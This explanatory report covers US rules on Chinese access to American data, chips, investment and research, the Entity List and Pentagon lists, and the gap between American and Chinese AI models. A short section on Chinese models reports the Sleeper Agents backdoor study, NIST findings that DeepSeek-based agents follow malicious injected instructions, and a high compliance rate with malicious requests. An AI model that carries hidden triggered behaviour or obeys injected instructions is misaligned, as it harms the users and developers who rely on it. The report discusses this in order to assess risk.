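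The restrictions apply to dealings with "covered persons". These include companies based in China, companies that are at least half Chinese-owned, foreigners who work for either kind of company, and people who live mainly in China. A Chinese citizen living in Boston is not a covered person, and a company organised under American law normally isn't either, even if its parent is in Hangzhou. This makes the rule narrower than Anthropic's ownership test, which would bar such a subsidiary. The hospital could sell its scans to the Hangzhou company's California subsidiary, but the subsidiary could not license them to its parent. The rule also bans deals designed to evade it.

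An American company that sells bulk data to a non-Chinese foreign buyer, such as a French company, must contractually bar it from reselling the data to Chinese buyers. If the American company learns that the buyer has violated this ban, it has 14 days to report it.

The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page describes these measures as "effectively export controls" and lists AI development among China's possible uses of the data. Most of the department's reasoning, however, concerns espionage, blackmail and the tracking of American officials. The thresholds suit those concerns better than they suit AI, because a hundred genomes would be of little use for training a model but could help a foreign spy agency identify an intelligence officer's relatives.

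### Sharing training data with a Chinese partner

Several of the rule's examples involve AI. In one, an American company collects location data from self-driving cars and illegally licenses it to its Chinese parent for machine learning. In another, the American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The parent's subscription counts as data brokerage if the subsidiary knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce its training data. An American developer that trained a model on patient records would therefore need to test whether the model leaks them before licensing it to a Chinese customer.

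The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that an American company may receive data from a Chinese partner.

Whether the rule covers joint research depends largely on whether one side pays the other. Suppose the Hangzhou company's two researchers and their American co-authors are studying scans of 15,000 patients. If neither side pays the other, sharing the scans is not data brokerage, and the rule does not apply. If the Hangzhou company gives the university a grant on condition that it shares the scans, the transfer is illegal. The Chinese researchers would see the same images in both cases, so the distinction does little to reduce the intelligence risk, but it keeps ordinary academic work out of a rule that the department wrote for commercial channels.

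Georgia Tech tells its researchers that access to data includes remote access "by any means", so letting a paying Chinese partner log in to a server in Atlanta counts as access, just as mailing the partner a hard drive would. The Justice Department exempts work done under a federal grant, but the agency that awards the grant may impose its own limits.

The rule also leaves out some of the data AI developers value most. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that Chinese laboratories buy specialised training data built by American firms. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor lead this industry, which emerged because text collected from the web no longer meets developers' needs. A set of hard programming problems with experts' solutions, for example, contains no sensitive personal data, so Part 202 does not cover it.

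Dagher argues that officials could stop these sales under existing law. They may be able to use the export regulations, because unpublished training data could count as technology or software. Whether a sale needed a licence would usually depend on the buyer. Selling such data to Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, would be much riskier than selling it to Moonshot, which was not listed as of mid-October.

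### A rule with little enforcement

Breaking the data rule can cost a company $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The department did not make civil enforcement a priority until July 2025, and requirements for audits and background checks on business partners took effect that October.

Licata, who helped run the programme at the Justice Department, wrote in August 2026 that it had been largely inert since April 2025 and had yet to bring its first civil cases. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request includes no money for the programme. The department had estimated that the programme needed about $15 million a year, a tenth of what the COINS Act authorises annually for the outbound investment programme. Licata is obviously attached to the programme, but the budget figures support the complaint.

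There is good evidence that Americans' data is for sale. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as foreign buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 American service members for 12 to 32 cents each. In filings with California covering 2025, 33 data brokers reported selling data to, or sharing it with, parties tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The filings do not prove that anyone broke the federal rule, since some of the sales may have come before the rule took effect in April or involved datasets below its size thresholds, but a regulator with enough staff could find out whether anyone did.

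By March 2026, state governments had begun more than a dozen lawsuits and investigations over transfers of data to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Companies Comb China Data Protocols as Regulators Crack Down* (2026). A 2024 federal law forbids data brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to foreign adversaries, but it covers only brokers that did not collect the data themselves. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it case by case.

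### What researchers may share

American and Chinese scientists may generally work together on AI. The EAR do not apply to published information or to the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers lose this exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may still check a draft for its own trade secrets, as long as the review only delays publication.

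The joint paper on medical imaging would normally qualify for the exemption, so the American group could discuss its methods and early results with the Hangzhou researchers. The exemption would not cover a confidential processor design that a chipmaker had lent the group. Showing the design to the Chinese co-authors could require a licence, as could showing it to a Chinese doctoral student in the same building. Shipping a prototype scanner to Hangzhou would be an export even if the paper describing it were freely available.

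The same distinction applies to Chinese universities on the Entity List, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology. An American professor may write a paper with a colleague there, but needs a licence to send that colleague an ordinary laboratory computer. Many American universities discourage such partnerships because sharing even one unpublished file during an otherwise lawful exchange could be a violation.

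Federal grants carry conditions separate from export law. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate bilaterally with China without specific authorisation. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 excludes members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded research projects. These programmes reward scientists for work that may include passing on technology or hiding their foreign ties. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped giving institutions in China access to its restricted databases, which hold genetic and health data on many thousands of Americans.

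### Attempts to restrict joint AI research

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban Americans from conducting AI research in China or with Chinese organisations, and stop imports and exports of AI technology between the two countries. It has not become law. Later that year the House added the SAFE Research Act to its defence bill. The measure would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated, including by co-writing papers, with institutions tied to foreign adversaries. Congress left it out of the final act in December 2025.

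Its supporters relied on a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which counted about 1,400 papers with Pentagon funding and Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions linked to China's defence research and industry. The count shows that the Pentagon did little to discourage such partnerships, but it does not measure how much China gained from them. Anyone could read the published papers, so the Chinese partners' additional benefit came from working with the Americans, who presumably learned from them as well.

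American and Chinese institutions still collaborate on AI research, but the work has slowed. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but grew by only 2.1 per cent between 2020 and 2021. *Wired* counted 141 such papers among the 5,290 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 (2.7 per cent), compared with 134 among 4,497 in 2024 (3.0 per cent). These figures classify authors by institution rather than nationality, so the many Chinese researchers at American universities are not counted as Chinese.

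Official cooperation is narrower than cooperation between scientists. The two governments signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and usually renewed it every five years. The version they signed in December 2024 covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds protections for researchers' safety and requires data sharing to be reciprocal. The agreement doesn't restrict universities or companies, which never needed it to work together.

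Diplomats have treated AI safety as a separate subject. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement and created no inspections or joint research. The discussion of distillation in Chengdu in July 2026 was about a commercial grievance.

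### Why Chinese models raise different concerns

Restrictions on Chinese models aim to protect the Americans who use them, whereas rules on chips, investment and data aim to keep those things from China. Arguments about military modernisation and a general American lead therefore hardly apply to the models. Officials worry about data exposure, hidden behaviour in the models and dependence on Chinese suppliers. How serious these dangers are depends a great deal on how an American company runs the model.

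Data exposure is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to servers in China, where the company must assist state intelligence work. An American clinic that paid for DeepSeek's API and sent it records of 12,000 patients would be making a restricted transaction under the Justice Department's rule. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so if the clinic downloaded them and ran the model on its own isolated computers, DeepSeek would receive none of the data.

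Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out, because a downloaded model keeps the behaviour it learned in training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The study shows that a developer could plant such a trigger, though there is no public proof that a Chinese company has done so.

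The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that in its tests, DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 27 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how easily outsiders could take over software agents built on DeepSeek's models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that agents using the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. In a separate test of ways to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the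 American models. Both results point to weak safeguards, which an American developer's models could also have. The results justify testing each model before use, but provide little evidence about Chinese models that NIST did not test.

American companies might build products that depend on cheap Chinese models, then struggle to replace those models if Beijing or the developer cut off new versions. The companies could keep their products running on weights they had already downloaded, but they would lose improvements and security fixes. The harm would therefore be more gradual and easier to manage than losing a cloud service overnight.

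### Bans on government devices

Governments in the United States have started by restricting their own use of Chinese AI. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025, days after it became popular, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems.

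These bans have attracted little opposition. Governments handle unusually sensitive data and can choose another supplier at modest cost, and private companies remain free to make their own choices.

### The dispute of summer 2026

A broader fight began in July 2026 after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones. Within days, the White House was weighing a ban on business use of Chinese models, according to Dagher. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already considered blocking access to Chinese models in 2025.

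Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and CrowdStrike, whose researchers had found the flaws in DeepSeek's code. The letter argues that models anyone can download strengthen competition and American leadership. The signatories accept that unlawful copying of closed models is a real problem, but want it handled through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter never directly mentions China. The companies could therefore oppose a ban on Chinese models without defending the Chinese developers.

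Nearly 200 start-ups objected on more practical grounds, saying that the loss of inexpensive models would raise their costs and make them more reliant on large sellers of closed models. This is a serious objection for small companies. Suppose one runs a Chinese model on rented servers for $10,000 a month and would have to pay $50,000 a month for comparable answers from a closed model. The extra $480,000 a year could otherwise pay for several engineers. A ban would help such a company only if it removed a danger that testing and isolating the model could not.

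The signatories had interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own stakes in start-ups that want cheap models. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, which is more surprising because both mostly sell closed models. Microsoft's longer published list also includes Amazon and the chipmaker AMD. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the support was genuine, and signing was easy for a company that did not want to look afraid of competition.

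Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company also opposed a blanket ban, according to TechRepublic. He favoured keeping lower-risk open models available and requiring stronger evaluations of those that could cause serious harm. He also called for tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

Neither camp wanted to ban Chinese models as such, so the two were closer than the missing signature suggested. They differed over whether very capable open models need special rules. Amodei's test is based on what a model can do, so it would treat dangerous American and Chinese models alike. It would not address hidden triggers or dependence, because those risks vary with who made the model.

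### What Washington has decided since

By mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese models. Zhou reports that David Sacks suggested companies' own defences against distillation could reduce the need for the government to intervene in open models. In June the administration shelved additions to the Entity List that would have restricted what Americans send to DeepSeek but left them free to download its models. An interagency panel had already approved the additions, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

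The Commerce Department could try to impose a wider ban by using its power to block technology from foreign adversaries that poses an unacceptable security risk. Licata counts only two uses of this power since 2019, against Kaspersky's antivirus software and certain connected vehicles. Open models would be harder to block, because thousands of Americans already have copies. Officials could pressure cloud companies that host Chinese models, but would have much more trouble finding a model on a private server.

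Congress has focused on government purchasing. A House bill introduced on 1 October, H.R. 10670, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It would also cover software built on such models, so an American company could not sell a federal agency a document search tool that ran on Alibaba's Qwen.

The Senate's defence bill for 2027 contains a similar ban for the Pentagon. Section 1651 names ten developers, including Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Huawei. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October. The act had not yet passed in early December.

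Section 1651 also covers "derivative models", which get a substantial part of their weights or training from a restricted model. This would stop a contractor from renaming Qwen and selling it as American, but it could also cover models built on American ones. For example, in January 2025 DeepSeek released a version of Meta's Llama that it had further trained on R1's answers. A contractor could easily avoid that model because DeepSeek is in its name. An unlabelled model would be much harder to check if its American developer had bought training data from a supplier that used Qwen to write some of it.

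## How the Entity List and other blacklists fit with these rules

Section 1651 restricts Chinese developers by name, as American agencies have done with Chinese technology companies for years. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, the Pentagon's 1260H list mainly affects military contracts, and a Treasury list restricts trading in companies' shares. Zhipu is on the Entity List but not the Pentagon's list, while Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list but not the Entity List.

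### How a company gets on and off the Entity List

The Commerce Department created the Entity List in 1997 to keep American goods out of foreign weapons programmes. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a company is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can add a company by majority vote, and officials don't have to warn the company or hear its side. The listing takes effect when BIS publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, usually with a sentence or two of reasons.

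Once a company is on the Entity List, an exporter needs a licence to send it anything its entry covers, which is usually everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). That includes goods that ordinarily need no licence for China, such as office laptops and commercial software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews most of these applications under a presumption of denial.

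For some companies, BIS adds a footnote that brings more foreign-made goods under US control. Cleary describes footnote 5, which concerns the supply of chipmaking equipment. Selling certain machines to a company with this footnote can require a US licence even if the machines were made in Asia. BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip inside such a machine came from a production line with at least one American tool. Many sales from allied countries are exempt.

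The Entity List controls exports to a listed company, but it doesn't stop Americans from paying the company, buying its products or downloading the models it publishes. The Treasury's main sanctions list is much harsher, because it freezes a company's assets and bans nearly all dealings with it.

A listed company can ask the committee to remove it. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that preparing a request takes 15 hours. That seems low for a company that has to rebut evidence it may never have seen. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so one department can block a request that all the others support.

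Some companies get off the Entity List quickly. In October 2025 BIS listed Chinese units of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, over components found in drones used by Iranian-backed groups. Ten days after Arrow took action, BIS let it resume normal business, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). Arrow could promise to change how it screened its customers. A Chinese AI developer listed for helping the military would find it harder to get off, because it would have to persuade the Pentagon, among others, that it had stopped helping or had never helped.

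### The AI listings of 2025

BIS added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It accused them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

The Trump administration continued to add Chinese organisations to the list. On 25 March 2025 BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute known for its open models and annual conference, and linked it to work on large AI models and advanced chips for defence. The academy also rejected the allegation. On the same day BIS listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, for helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military.

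These reasons are too brief for outsiders to judge. Almost any capable AI developer in China could be said to do research that advances military modernisation, and BIS did not explain why it chose Zhipu over its competitors. BIS has listed other AI companies for different reasons. It added SenseTime, which makes face recognition software, in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

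A company's absence from the list doesn't mean that officials consider it harmless, as the shelved listing of DeepSeek shows.

### What a listing leaves open

The Entity List restricts only items subject to the EAR, so it did little to stop a listed company from renting computing power. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item. A company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre uses them, but the operator receives them. After January 2025 an American shop needed a licence to send Zhipu a $600 laptop, but a foreign cloud provider could generally rent Zhipu 1,000 B200s without one, which would cost about $80 million at the price Tencent agreed to pay.

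By the same reasoning, an American model's answers are probably not exports. A listing still makes these services riskier to provide. If an American cloud company emails Zhipu an unpublished technical manual or a software key, it may need a licence that it would not need for an unlisted Chinese customer.

American money is not an item subject to the EAR either, but the Treasury's investment programme already filled much of this gap. The programme took effect two weeks before BIS listed Zhipu, so American funds could no longer buy private stakes in the company almost at once.

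The November 2026 rule on data centres, section 744.24, closed the largest part of the rental gap without using the Entity List. Cloud providers need a licence for a large rental to any company headquartered in China, including Zhipu. BIS has not published a stricter standard for reviewing applications that involve listed customers. Listed companies can still make smaller rentals, rent inside the United States, and use APIs where the developer permits it.

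The Treasury's October proposal would similarly make a listing matter less, since it would ban private investment in all Chinese AI developers. In AI, rules based on nationality are coming to cover much of what lists used to cover. The Entity List still matters for ordinary goods, unpublished technology and closed model weights, because an unlisted Chinese company can often receive these without a licence.

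### The 50 per cent rule and its suspension

BIS listed the parent company, Inspur Group, in March 2023. It listed the six subsidiaries two years later because they were legally separate companies. As the law firm Fenwick explains, restrictions under BIS's lists have not historically extended to companies that a listed party owns. The Treasury's sanctions do extend to them, under the 50 Percent Rule.

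On 29 September 2025, BIS adopted a similar approach, known as the Affiliates Rule. It covered any company in which one or more listed parties together owned at least 50 per cent (Thompson Hine, 2025). It applied to owners on the Entity List and on the Military End-User List, a BIS list of companies that support foreign armed forces. If Zhipu owned 30 per cent of a robotics start-up and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence owned 20 per cent, the rule would have covered the start-up even if neither could control it alone.

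The Treasury applies its own ownership rule separately at each level of a corporate chain, much as it traces an American investor's subsidiaries under the investment programme. If a restricted subsidiary owns at least half of another company, that company is restricted too, even if the listed parent's indirect stake is below 50 per cent.

BIS put the rule into force immediately. Fenwick notes that this caused trouble for exporters that couldn't readily find out who owned their customers. A maker of laboratory instruments with 3,000 foreign customers would have had to identify the owners of each one.

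The rule lasted about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025. The United States had agreed to suspend it for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended the worldwide application of the rare earth export controls it had announced on 9 October. Thompson Hine points out that the US suspension applied to every country, so it also benefited affiliates of listed companies that had nothing to do with China.

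The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted, as Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned companies in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. At the last moment, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It gave no reason for the extension in its notice and put off considering the comments it had received on the original rule.

The timing suggests another exchange. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. On 9 November, China's commerce ministry said it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for two more months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the ministry attributed the decision to the latest round of trade talks.

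As of early December, BIS's lists therefore restrict only the companies and addresses named on them. A listed company can set up a subsidiary and have it buy American laptops until officials notice and list the subsidiary too. The exporter still needs a licence if it knows that the subsidiary will pass the laptops to its parent, but this is hard to prove.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for advanced chips, because their licence requirement already depends on where the buyer or its parent is headquartered. The rule would matter more for ordinary equipment, and for foreign companies that are half owned by a listed Chinese company but headquartered elsewhere.

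The two years between the listing of Inspur's parent and the listing of its subsidiaries suggest that the suspension leaves more than a small gap in coverage. If the gap were small, supporters could reasonably argue that a rule on laptops was worth suspending to obtain rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The short extension is also hard on exporters, who must decide whether to pay for ownership checks that they may not need in January.

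### Ownership, headquarters and control

The Affiliates Rule is based on whether a company's owners are on a list. Section 744.24 is based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, regardless of the lists. The investment rule's test for whether a company is Chinese doesn't use the lists either, but it covers the place of incorporation, the main place of business and the combined stake of Chinese owners, including individual citizens.

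The rules can therefore apply differently to the same company. The table uses Lanhe AI, an invented Beijing developer on the Entity List, and the Hangzhou company from earlier examples, which is not on any list and has no owners who are. All the businesses in the first column develop AI, have their headquarters outside China and are not themselves on any list.

| Business | Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Section 744.24 | Investment rule in force |
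|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by the Hangzhou company | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Norwegian joint venture, half owned by Lanhe AI and half by a Norwegian company | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Singapore start-up, 55 per cent owned by two Chinese citizens who live there | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Singapore start-up, 40 per cent owned by Lanhe AI and 60 per cent by Singaporeans | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

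An exporter can easily apply the headquarters test to the Hangzhou company's subsidiary by tracing its ownership to the ultimate parent. The test is hard to apply to the joint venture because it has two equal owners in different countries and no obvious ultimate parent. BIS expects exporters to check for Chinese ownership and control, so a cautious exporter would probably apply for a licence.

An ownership threshold gives a clear result if the exporter can find out who owns the shares, but it is easy to avoid. Lanhe AI could escape the Affiliates Rule by selling 1 per cent of the joint venture to a friendly investor. The control test in the Treasury's October proposal, which Rhodium Group describes, would make the investment rules harder to avoid in this way. It could even cover the start-up in the last row, if Lanhe AI had a contractual right to choose its managers. But a list of shareholders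 wouldn't show investors this right, and the founders may not disclose it.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies every year until 2030. To be listed, a company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States and provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. It must also have sufficient ties to the Chinese armed forces or be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) notes that affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology can be enough to make a company such a contributor.

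The Pentagon posted a version of the 2026 list in February and withdrew it within minutes without explanation, Fortune (2026) reported. The version it published in June was almost identical, except that it kept two Chinese memory chip makers that the February version had left out, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The list now has 188 entities, up from roughly 130 a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026).

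It includes several of China's largest AI and cloud companies. The reasons in the table come from the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). The state assets commission manages the central government's shares in companies.

| Company | The Pentagon's stated reasons |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirect affiliation with the state assets commission; affiliation with the industry ministry |
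| Baidu | The same as for Alibaba |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the armed forces |
| Huawei | Indirect affiliation with the state assets commission; direct affiliation with the industry ministry |
| Inspur | Affiliation with the industry ministry, the state assets commission and the defence industry regulator |
| SenseTime | Indirect affiliation with the state assets commission; affiliation with the industry ministry |
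| China Telecom, including its cloud subsidiary Tianyi Cloud | Direct ownership and control by the state assets commission |

The notice does not explain what these affiliations consist of, such as whether Alibaba helped to build a weapon or only took part in one of the industry ministry's programmes. The ministry regulates China's internet and telecommunications companies, so nearly every large technology company deals with it. It also oversees the defence industry regulator, which gives the Pentagon some reason for concern. For smaller companies such as the robot maker Unitree, one stated reason is the title "Little Giant", which the Chinese government awards to promising specialist companies.

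The notice names neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot. The law limits the list to companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, so a developer with no American business might not qualify even if it worked closely with the Chinese military.

### What the Pentagon's label does

According to Morrison Foerster, the listing alone does not impose sanctions or ban commercial dealings. Alibaba can still sell cloud services to a shop in Ohio. But since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not buy directly from a listed company. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that from 2027 the ban also covers buying a listed company's products or services through third parties. An American contractor that supplied the Pentagon with a service running on Alibaba's cloud would then have to find another cloud provider.

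The law also bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that hire a listed company's lobbyists. This has been a serious penalty because many Washington lobbyists also represent defence contractors. Alibaba dismissed dozens of lobbyists after the June listing, according to a person cited by Baptista and Chen.

The label is a warning sign for exporters because BIS has treated an earlier version of the Pentagon's list as a "red flag", according to Morrison Foerster. An American company that wants to sell to Alibaba should therefore check whether the goods will have a military use, which could require a licence under a separate part of the EAR. The label alone does not create a licence requirement, and BIS has approved large sales of H200s to companies that carry it.

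The October proposal would make some investment restrictions depend directly on the list, though mostly outside AI. For example, American investors could back an independent maker of connections for supercomputers after notifying the Treasury, but they could not back an Inspur subsidiary that made the same product.

### Why companies can fight one list more easily than the other

Chinese companies have had some success against the Pentagon in court. On 7 August 2026, a federal judge in Washington barred the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec. The judge found that all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The June notice had described WuXi as indirectly owned by the state assets commission and indirectly affiliated with the armed forces and the defence industry regulator.

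Baptista and Chen report that an appeals court ruled partly in favour of the drone maker DJI the same month. It ordered a lower court to reconsider whether unclassified records supported the claim that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. On 26 October, Alibaba won an injunction against the lobbying rule. The injunction does not cover Alibaba's place on the list, which the company is still contesting.

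These rulings are preliminary and depend on the evidence about each company, but they suggest that the Pentagon's evidence may not fully support its conclusions. Alibaba's entry relies on the same kind of loosely described affiliation as WuXi's.

Of the two lists, the Entity List has the greater legal effect on exports and is much harder for a company to challenge. WuXi relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but ECRA exempts BIS's export control decisions from that act's provisions on judicial review. Zhipu could try a constitutional claim, but courts seldom give much constitutional protection to foreign companies without a substantial American presence.

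### The Treasury's list of military-industrial companies

The Treasury keeps a separate list of companies in what it calls the Chinese military-industrial complex. DLA Piper traces its legal basis to section 1237, an older law on Chinese military companies that authorised the president to use emergency economic powers. Americans generally may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on this list, or securities that give exposure to them. A company on the Pentagon's list isn't automatically added to the Treasury's, though Morrison Foerster thinks it is more likely to be.

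The outbound investment programme exempts publicly traded shares, but the Treasury list bars Americans from buying such shares in the companies it names. The Treasury added SenseTime in December 2021, just before the company's planned public share sale in Hong Kong, and SenseTime had to postpone the sale and exclude American investors. An American can buy Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong but not SenseTime's, although BIS has put both companies on the Entity List.

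### Three companies compared

The last table compares three private companies. Lanhe AI is on the Entity List only. Tongshan Cloud, another invented company, has its headquarters in Shenzhen and is on the 1260H list only. The Hangzhou company is on no list and wholly owns a subsidiary with an office in Singapore. Each company makes a general chatbot that was trained with about as much computation as DeepSeek's V3 and is not intended for military use.

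The H100s are in a Norwegian data centre, unless the table says otherwise, so the special rule for Malaysia and four other countries does not apply. The two rentals fall on either side of the threshold in section 744.24, which is 12,000,000 TPP:

500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP

1,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000 TPP

| Activity | Lanhe AI (Entity List) | Tongshan Cloud (1260H list) | Hangzhou company and its Singapore subsidiary (unlisted) | What decides |
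|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent 500 H100s | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Section 744.24: below the threshold |
| Rent 1,000 H100s | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed | Section 744.24: headquarters in China |
| Rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No export of chips |
| Send requests to a closed US model | No licence needed, but leading developers refuse | No licence needed, but leading developers refuse | No licence needed; the subsidiary may get access from some developers | Developers' terms of service |
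| Receive a closed US model's weights | Licence needed; denial likely | Usually no licence, after checks for military use | Usually no licence | Entity List and end-use controls |
| Sell a private stake to a US fund | Banned | Notice required; ban proposed | Notice required; ban proposed | Treasury's investment rule |
| Co-write a published paper | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Exemption for published research |

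The Entity List changes the answer only in the rows for weights and investment. It would also matter if the American co-authors wanted to lend Lanhe AI a computer. The Pentagon's list changes very little, because none of these activities involves a Pentagon contract.

Whether a company can get API access depends on the developer. The Singapore subsidiary fails Anthropic's ownership test, but it might pass a test based only on the customer's location. Any of the three companies could download an open American model without a licence.

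If all three companies rented 500 H100s in the same data centre, the operator might need a licence, depending on whether BIS decides to add different customers' computing power together.

Lanhe AI could also improve its position by acting through a subsidiary that is not on the Entity List. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an American supplier could sell that subsidiary ordinary servers without a licence if the supplier had no reason to know that the parent would get them. The parent's listing would not by itself turn a notifiable investment in the subsidiary into a banned one, but the October proposal would count affiliates and so remove this option.

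The rental in Virginia is the most awkward result. BIS would by default refuse a license to export an office laptop to Lanhe AI, but no export rule stops an American cloud company from renting Lanhe AI 1,000 H100s in Virginia. Restoring the Affiliates Rule in January would not change this.

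## Effects on Chinese access, American firms and Beijing's policy

Lanhe AI and the Hangzhou company still have several legal ways to get computing power and models. It is harder to say how much the rules have held back real companies like them, because most of the measures are recent, several overlap, and both governments have kept changing their policies.

The order of events limits what the data can show about the restrictions' effects. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, so the American lead began before the restrictions. American developers have also had far more money to spend. OpenAI began blocking Chinese API traffic in July 2024, the Treasury's investment programme started in January 2025, and the rule on data centres took effect only on 19 November 2026. The available comparisons of American and Chinese models therefore date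 from a period when Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch measures the gap as the time Chinese developers take to match an American model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index allows Epoch to compare models even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks.

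More recent figures from Epoch AI compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of the country they come from. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind closed ones. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Since Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, the gap is a rough guide to their position, but it is an average over only a few months.

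Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gives a very different impression. It concluded that the gap between the two countries' models "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. That comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The scores come from a formula like the one used to rank chess players, so a percentage difference between them means little by itself. A lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which corresponds to the following chance of winning a vote:

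1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56

The American model would win about 56 per cent of direct comparisons. Both findings can be true, because voters on Arena mostly judge short exchanges. Someone drafting a letter may not notice a seven-month difference between models, but a software company that leaves a model to work alone for hours probably will notice it.

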